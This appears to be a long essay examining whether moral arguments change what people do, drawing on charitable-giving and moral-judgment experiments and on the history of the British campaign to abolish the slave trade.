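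Cokelet said the first trial was evidence that "reason can be in the driver's seat for some people", according to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*. The trials support only the weaker claim that a class built around a moral argument can change what some people buy. To find out whether the reasoning mattered, researchers would have to teach some groups a good argument and others a bad one, with the same facts, film and instructors. Paxton, Ungar and Greene made a similar comparison using the story of Julie and Mark, but they measured opinions about other people's conduct.

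### Singer's drowning child

The argument that the charity groups discussed goes back to Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin his clothes, but nearly everyone agrees that he ought to do it. He uses the example to support a general principle:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
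2. If people can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do so.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving to aid agencies the money they would otherwise spend on luxuries.
4. So they ought to give that money.

Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference, and that the duty to help is no weaker when many other people could help too. A bather who sees ten others watching the child drown must still help, even if they do nothing.

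The second premise is the one to question, since a person can agree that the child in the pond should be saved without accepting it. The rescuer can go home after saving the one child, but a donor who has saved one life can save another, so the principle requires her to keep giving until she would have to sacrifice something as important as what her next gift would prevent. Singer accepted this conclusion, but a critic can treat it as a counterexample and look for a narrower principle, perhaps one about emergencies in which a particular person depends on you. Singer would then ask why an emergency matters more than a child who dies slowly of a preventable disease.

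### Argument against a child's photograph

Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, turned Singer's argument into an appeal of about five paragraphs. They added an evolutionary explanation of why nearby children move us more than distant ones, and told readers they need not act on this bias. The emotional appeal described and pictured Aisha, a girl in Chad whom a charity had helped. Participants had a chance of winning $100 and decided in advance how much of it they would give to an effective charity. The analysis covered 975 American adults.

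| What participants read | Average pledge |
|---|---|
| No appeal | $35.66 |
| Argument | $41.83 |
| Aisha's story | $45.51 |
| Story, then argument | $43.94 |
| Argument, then story | $47.40 |

Many psychologists had expected emotional appeals to do much better than arguments, and an earlier experiment had found that adding statistics to a story about a child reduced donations. In this experiment, adding the argument did not significantly reduce the story's effect. But the evidence that the argument works alone is fairly weak, because its effect was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only increases in giving, and the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. The experiment was also too small to show that the argument and the story are equally effective.

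The argument may not have worked by convincing people. Those who read it were no more likely than those who read nothing to say that they had a moral responsibility to help children in severe poverty, which is roughly the argument's conclusion, but they did report being more upset. Lindauer and colleagues acknowledge that "rational" and "emotional" are only rough labels, and that the argument may have worked partly or entirely through feeling.

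### A contest for a persuasive argument

In *Engaging Charitable Giving*, Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022) compared philosophical arguments with a story about a child whose life had been improved by donations. Schwitzgebel recalls that in their early attempts, emotionally moving stories increased donations, but ordinary philosophical arguments never did.

Schwitzgebel wondered whether he and his colleagues had written unconvincing arguments, so he and Fiery Cushman offered $1,000, half of it for charity, to whoever could write one that persuaded people to give. Entrants had to avoid stories, particular individuals and vivid emotional content. From about 100 entries, the organisers chose 20 and tested them on about 2,500 people, each of whom had a one in ten chance of receiving $10 and could give part of it away. They then tested the five best on new participants and had a control group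 read a passage from a school science textbook.

All five finalists increased donations, which averaged between $3.32 and $3.98, compared with $2.58 in the control group. The final round used new participants, so luck in the first round cannot explain why the finalists beat the control group. The winning entry, by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, was about trachoma, an infection that slowly blinds children and that a $25 donation can treat. Lindauer and Singer argued that most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight, and that the suffering of a child in a poor country must matter more than a thousandth as much as their own child's.

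Adriano Mannino's entry did almost as well, with an average of $3.84. Mannino asked readers to imagine a red button that gives them $10 and exposes four children to a serious risk of malaria. Few people would want to press it. A second, green button costs $10 and pays for bed nets that protect four children from that risk. Mannino argued that keeping the $10 is very similar to pressing the red button, because the reader has $10 and the children are in danger either way. A deontologist can reply that endangering children is worse than failing to protect them. The argument appeals to consistency, but readers who accept this distinction won't feel inconsistent.

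Each participant could expect only about a dollar. The control group had read about physics, so some of the effect may come from being reminded of poor children. To find out what made some entries better than others, Cushman, Schwitzgebel and two colleagues tested 90 of them on about 9,000 people. In a first analysis, *What types of argument convince people* (2024), people gave more after reading arguments that mentioned children, a particular hardship, or something definite that $10 could buy. Six arguments moved from concern for someone close to concern for distant people, as Singer's does, and donations after reading these averaged $3.85, compared with $3.38 for the rest.

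Appeals to self-interest, such as the claim that giving feels good, were associated with smaller donations ($3.22 against $3.49). This is surprising if people give only when it suits them, though the appeal may have reminded them that they could keep the money. Arguments that answered objections also did slightly worse. Philosophers usually think that answering objections improves an argument, so readers may not have been judging these arguments by their quality. But many arguments combined several features, and the analysis looked at each feature separately, so it can't show which feature made the difference.

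A reader who teaches Singer's essay commented that several students had been persuaded to give, but those the teacher later asked had not kept giving after the semester. A single donation in an experiment is a poor measure of whether someone has made helping others a lasting aim. *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, which reports three further experiments with a Singer-style argument, calls the evidence on rational appeals inconclusive.

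### When other people's reasons persuade

Experiments on moral judgment rather than conduct suggest that arguments have less effect. In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (2018), Matthew Stanley and colleagues at Duke University asked people to choose between two options in moral dilemmas. Participants then read reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both, and chose again. Those who read only opposing reasons changed their minds more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the difference was small, and most people in every group kept their first answer.

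Participants who kept their answers after reading an objection were not necessarily rationalising. Dilemmas usually have obvious reasons on both sides, so they may have already considered the objection. Better evidence of rationalisation is that participants rated the reasons for their own choice more highly than the reasons against it. They may have been defending a choice they had already made, but they may also have made that choice because they found the reasons for it stronger.

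People's moral judgments can also change when nobody offers a reason. Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked people to judge the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, about a week apart, and some of their judgments changed. Researchers therefore need a control group, as the Riverside trials had, to show that an argument caused a change.

In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel found an argument that worked better. Their participants strongly agreed with the utilitarian principle of doing whatever saves the most lives. They then read about a surgeon who could save several patients by killing one healthy person for the organs, and most of them thought the killing would be wrong. Afterwards they were less confident in the principle, and this lower confidence lasted for at least several hours.

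Thomson argued against Foot's principle in this way in 1985. The experiment shows that people can change their general moral beliefs in response to reasons. But the participants kept the intuition about the surgeon and changed the principle, so Haidt can accept the result. He would find the result harder to explain if people had given up a strong intuition just as readily to save a principle.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people evolved to reason mainly to persuade others and judge what others tell them, which may explain why reasons work in some settings and not in others. When people produce arguments, they look for points on their own side and settle for the first one that seems good enough, because a listener will object if it isn't. They are more careful when they judge someone else's argument, since they risk accepting something false. On this view,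 people often rationalise when they think alone, but those who disagree can correct one another when they reason together.

Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Mercier tested part of this theory in 2016 with a version of the trick from the Swedish moral survey. People explained their answers to some logical problems, then evaluated explanations presented as other people's, one of which was secretly their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected it, and they were more likely to do so when it was wrong. So people could find faults that they had missed when making the argument themselves.

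Unlike logical problems, moral questions often lack correct answers that people can recognise once someone explains them. Stanley's participants favoured their own side even though they were judging reasons that other people had supplied. Mercier and Sperber can reply that people also look for objections to conclusions they dislike, and that nobody was there to answer those objections. That is reasonable, but it means their theory predicts persuasion only when people are willing to listen and can argue back.

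The Riverside classes came closer to these conditions than the online experiments did. Students could say that animals don't matter much, or that one person's choices make no difference, and someone in the room could reply. The theory may also help explain why ethics professors eat about as much meat as other philosophers. They know the arguments well, but usually nobody is there to question their excuses when they choose what to eat.

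An adviser can also persuade people without giving any reasons. In a 2025 paper, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave people advice about a moral dilemma and told them it came from either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. Only some of the advice included an argument, and people were no more likely to follow that advice, whichever source they thought it came from. The researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a difficult choice. This explanation is less likely to apply at Riverside, because students who liked meat already had an easy way out: they could ignore the class and order their usual meal.

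## The campaign against the British slave trade: argument and self-interest

The trials with meat followed students for three years at most, and the students had little to lose by changing what they ate for lunch. The campaign against the British slave trade took two decades and sought to end a profitable business. In the eighteenth century British merchants were the largest buyers of captives in Africa, and planters in the Caribbean used them to grow sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Both sides argued in public throughout, so we can check what people did when someone refuted their reasons.

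### Clarkson's prize essay

In *The History of the Rise, Progress and Accomplishment of the Abolition*, Thomas Clarkson describes how he came to the subject through a student competition. In 1785 Peter Peckard, the vice-chancellor of Cambridge, set a Latin essay prize question on whether it is right to make slaves of others against their will. Clarkson had won a prize the year before and thought he would lose his reputation if he didn't win again. He knew nothing about the slave trade, but he knew Peckard had preached against it, so he decided to write about it.

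Clarkson had only a few weeks. He read the papers of a dead friend who had worked in the trade, and found most of the rest of his evidence through a book by the Quaker Anthony Benezet, which led him to older writers who had lived in Africa. Many of them had been traders themselves. He reasoned that such men were unlikely to incriminate themselves more than they had to, and could not have slanted their accounts to influence a debate that had not yet begun.

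Thomas Clarkson had looked forward to inventing arguments for his prize essay on slavery, but the facts distressed him so much that he could hardly sleep. He won, and on the ride back to London he kept trying to persuade himself that the essay could not be true. Each time, he considered his sources and concluded that it was. He sat down by the road in Hertfordshire and decided that, if it was true, "it was time some person should see these calamities to their end".

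The next year he published the essay in English and told a dinner party that he was ready to devote himself to the cause. The next morning he had doubts and went into the woods to think. He could answer his worries about information, allies and money. The hardest thing to give up was his career, since he was already a deacon with excellent prospects in the Church and, he admits, was ambitious. After thinking for more than two hours, he decided to give it up.

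Clarkson began much like the advocates Nietzsche complained about, because he chose a side that would please his examiner and then looked for arguments. He may have talked himself into that view, as the Swedish participants did when they explained answers they had never given. But those participants had nothing to lose by changing their views, while Clarkson had a strong motive to find a mistake in his essay, looked for one and found none. By his own account, his judgment depended on whether the facts were true, so it was responsive to reasons. He wrote that account after the campaign had succeeded, though, and he credited his final decision to "a higher Power" rather than to an argument.

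Evidence also persuaded Thomas Powys, one of the first members of Parliament Clarkson approached. Powys sympathised with the cause but doubted that people could be as wicked as the essay claimed. Clarkson asked for an example of what he doubted, and Powys chose the story of 132 captives whom a ship's crew had thrown into the sea alive to defraud the insurers. Clarkson borrowed a shorthand record of the trial. Powys read it, accepted the story, and began handing out copies of the essay.

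### Petitions, sugar and the two acts

In May 1787 Clarkson joined a mostly Quaker committee in London to campaign against the slave trade. The committee did not ask Parliament to free anyone. Many abolitionists expected planters to treat enslaved workers better once they could no longer buy replacements. William Wilberforce led the campaign in the House of Commons, while Clarkson travelled from port to port collecting evidence. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) recounts that pamphlets, poems, sermons and pictures about the trade soon spread across Britain.

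The table's figures for Manchester and for the 1833 petitions come from a review in The New York Review of Books, and the number of people who gave up sugar is Clarkson's rough estimate.

| | What the public did | What Parliament did |
|---|---|---|
| 1787–88 | About two thirds of Manchester's eligible men signed the first petition, and about 100 petitions followed | Limited how many captives a ship could carry |
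| 1791–92 | About 300,000 people gave up sugar, and about 390,000 signed 519 petitions | The Commons voted to end the trade from 1796, but the Lords blocked the measure |
| 1806–07 | Campaigners revived the cause after a long lull | Banned the supply of captives to foreign colonies, then the whole British trade |
| 1833 | Almost 1.5 million people signed 5,252 petitions, one of which carried 187,000 women's signatures | Passed an act to free about 800,000 people and paid their owners £20 million |

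In a 1791 pamphlet, William Fox argued for boycotting sugar on the grounds that whoever buys the product takes part in the crime. He calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could save one person from slavery or death by abstaining for 21 months. The calculation, though very simple, answers the objection that one customer makes no difference. The boycott did not reduce the country's demand for sugar for long. British consumption rose by 80% between 1785 and 1805, despite rising prices. More people were willing to sign petitions, which required much less sacrifice, than to change what they ate.

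The French Revolution then made all reform look dangerous, and Wilberforce's motions failed for years. Abolitionists recovered partly by appealing to national interest. They presented a partial ban in 1806 as a wartime measure, since it stopped British merchants from supplying enslaved people to rival colonies. The Commons passed the full ban the next year by 283 votes to 16. Planters did not treat enslaved people much better afterwards, so abolitionists began to campaign against slavery itself. The 1833 act still made most of the people it freed work unpaid as "apprentices" for about four more years.

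### Three defences of slavery

In one sentence of his *Life of Samuel Johnson* (1791), James Boswell argued that God had sanctioned slavery in every age, that abolition would rob the owners, and that it would be cruel to Africans, because the trade saved them from massacre and brought them to a happier life. The last is a claim about facts, as are two other common defences, that enslaved people were unfit for freedom and that the country could not afford abolition.

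American slaveholders made a similar claim about happiness, writing at great length that their slaves were better off than wage workers in the North, whom employers dismissed in bad times. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson answers that a steady stream of people escaped from slavery to the North, while no stream of free workers went south and asked to be slaves. If the defence had depended on its factual premise, the escapes should have weakened it. Instead, in 1851 the Louisiana doctor Samuel Cartwright proposed that slaves who ran away had a mental disease, a theory under which no number of escapes could show that they were unhappy.

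Defenders of the British trade resisted evidence in a different way. In 1789 the Privy Council, a body of royal advisers, gave Parliament a long report on the trade. According to Clarkson, his opponents refused to argue from the report and got the Commons to hear their own witnesses. The following year they fought to keep out new witnesses for abolition, which suggests that they hadn't simply wanted better evidence.

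Some opponents of slavery believed that enslaved people were not ready for freedom. Agnes Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, summarises Anderson's example of Nicolas de Condorcet, a French philosopher who thought slavery violated human rights but wanted to end it over decades. He feared that people freed at once would take revenge and the colonies would collapse. Yet he demanded equal rights for women immediately. Anderson sees bias in this, and it resembles the motivated use of principles in the experiments with Tyrone and Chip. Condorcet could have replied that women and enslaved people were in different situations, and that his fear was about the consequences, not about who deserved rights.

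His fear could at least be tested. When Antigua skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone at once in 1834, no wave of revenge followed. But many white observers still doubted that black people were fit for freedom, now because freed people in the colonies grew their own food and refused to work the old hours on sugar plantations, which these observers called laziness. Their reason had changed from predicted violence to idleness, but they were no less sure of the conclusion, which is what we would expect from rationalisation.

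The economic defence is more awkward for abolitionists because much of it was true. Liverpool merchants exaggerated in 1788 when they warned that limiting the number of captives on each ship would ruin the trade, which grew in the 1790s. But after 1807 planters could not replace enslaved workers who died. By 1834 the enslaved population had fallen by 10.8% in Jamaica and 25.3% in the newer sugar colonies. After emancipation, free workers would not accept the discipline that had made sugar so profitable.

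So abolitionists had to persuade people that profit could not justify the trade; they did not win by refuting this defence. Many of them had predicted that free labour would be more productive than slave labour, and on the sugar plantations they were mostly wrong. They did not ask for slavery back, but continuing to oppose it after this prediction failed does not make them rationalisers. Granville Sharp, for example, had said all along that no gain could outweigh people's basic rights, so he still had the reason that mattered most to him.

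### Anderson on power and resistance

Anderson attributes the failures of argument to the power of the people who were reasoning. People who can force others to obey easily confuse what they want with what is right, and no one they must answer to corrects them. John Newton, for instance, was deeply religious while he captained slave ships, and according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he felt no scruples about it until much later. Anderson thinks contention corrects this bias, and by contention she means protest, disobedience, escape and revolt as well as argument. It disrupts the lives of the powerful until they have to listen, and it gives them evidence. An enslaved person who runs away shows that he does not accept his enslavement, and one who serves well as a soldier shows that he can handle freedom.

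On this view, argument still matters a good deal, but only once the powerful can no longer ignore it. However, contention can also succeed by force. An escape is evidence about slavery, but a revolt may persuade a government only that slavery has become expensive. Anderson also treats mass protest as strong evidence that people cannot jointly accept a practice, which in her view makes it wrong. But large numbers of Britons also petitioned Parliament against political rights for Catholics, so mass petitioning doesn't by itself show who is right. Animals and small children can't organise a movement either, yet people have passed laws to protect them.

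Tam objects that Anderson's account does not fit the British campaign. Most of those who led it, signed petitions or gave up sugar were white Britons. Black abolitionists such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano wrote important books, but they were a small minority. Enslaved people had also rebelled long before 1787, so their resistance alone cannot explain why the trade ended when it did. The objection is stronger for the 1807 act, which abolished the trade, than for the 1833 act, which abolished slavery, because the 1833 act came soon after tens of thousands of enslaved people had risen in Jamaica.

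Tam thinks the British public already knew slavery was wrong, and that abolitionists succeeded by convincing people that it was un-British. Her evidence that the public already knew is mixed. She quotes Robert Bisset, who wrote in 1805 that the whole nation had once approved of the slave trade, and that even keen defenders of English freedom had never questioned whether the trade was just. Bisset seems to describe people who had not thought of slavery as a moral problem at all, more than people who were ignoring their consciences.

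### Appiah on honour

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah also doubts that new arguments made the difference. He points out in *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?* that the case against slavery had been around for centuries. Slavery's defenders usually appealed to tradition, human nature or necessity, and people who ate sugar avoided thinking about where it came from. *The Honor Code* (2010) argues that a change in honour finally moved people to act. Appiah told Big Think that honour is an entitlement to respect under some code, and that people with a sense of honour want to deserve respect, not just receive it.

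A review of the book in The New York Review of Books describes three ways honour entered the campaign. During the American Revolution, Britons and Americans accused each other of hypocrisy about slavery, which made the issue a matter of national pride. Industrial towns later competed to send the earliest or largest petitions. And British workers came to feel that slavery degraded everyone who worked with their hands.

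The reviewer accepts that honour mattered but thinks Appiah underrates moral argument. Slavery had met hardly any organised protest for thousands of years, and Aristotle, Aquinas and Locke all defended some form of it. Even the Quakers owned and traded slaves until about 1760. The arguments against slavery may have existed for centuries, but large numbers of people first heard them in the late eighteenth century, and societies to end slavery appeared soon afterwards. I think this is a better reading than Appiah's, because the arguments could be old and still be new to most of the people who heard them then.

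Honour also needs argument more than Appiah's contrast suggests. The wish to deserve respect will lead someone to give up a practice only if she believes the practice is shameful, and somebody may have to convince her of that. *Honor and Moral Revolution* similarly argues that British workers already believed slavery was wrong, and that the pressure to be consistent led them to protest against it as an insult to their own honour. Honour would then supply the motive that an externalist thinks a moral belief can lack.

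### Williams, Drescher and economic interest

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, gave argument a much smaller role. He held that the Caribbean colonies had been declining since the American War of Independence and survived on trade protections that British capitalists no longer wanted. In his account, the colonies produced too much sugar, so Britain first stopped supplying them with enslaved workers and then ended slavery. Williams admired the abolitionists as propagandists, but if he was right, they won because their demands suited the economy.

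Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had acted against its economic interest under public pressure. He used trade statistics, which Williams had also relied on, to show that the colonies' trade with Britain grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. Their share of British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline only well after the ban. Britain could have dominated a growing world market for sugar and coffee. Most historians now agree that Williams was wrong about the decline.

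Drescher's figures don't rule out self-interest. The review in The New York Review of Books notes that many people at the time believed the colonies were in decline. Politicians act on what they believe about profits, not on what historians later calculate. Also, although Parliament gave up a valuable trade, most people who signed petitions owned no ships or plantations, and it is easier to follow a principle when someone else pays. Planters and slave merchants had the most to lose, and few of them changed their minds.

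Self-interest had overridden moral objections before. According to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, most early Protestant colonisers planned to employ free workers. They gave up the plan when European labourers demanded tolerable conditions and died in large numbers, while Spanish and Portuguese traders had captives for sale.

### How much one case can establish

It is hard to say whether abolition depended on Clarkson, the petitions or the revolts, because historians cannot know what would have happened without them. Nor can they directly observe why politicians voted as they did. The explanations are also partly compatible. For example, a manufacturer in Manchester might have read a pamphlet, felt ashamed of his country, and noticed that abolition would cost him nothing.

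In France, good arguments against slavery were not enough by themselves. Readers there knew the arguments of Condorcet and other critics, but abolitionists never combined steady leadership with mass support, and Napoleon restored slavery in 1802. France had also been through a revolution and lacked Britain's long habit of petitioning, so comparing the two countries can't show which differences mattered.

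The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the British movement to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed whether abolition was inevitable. The interview summary gives a reason to doubt it: people questioned slavery in many civilisations, and enslaved people resisted it, but a lasting campaign against it began only once. If moral reasoning reliably led people to reject slavery, we would expect several societies to have started such campaigns independently. Philosophers had been writing about justice for more than two thousand years by then, so a lack of skill in moral argument can't explain the delay.
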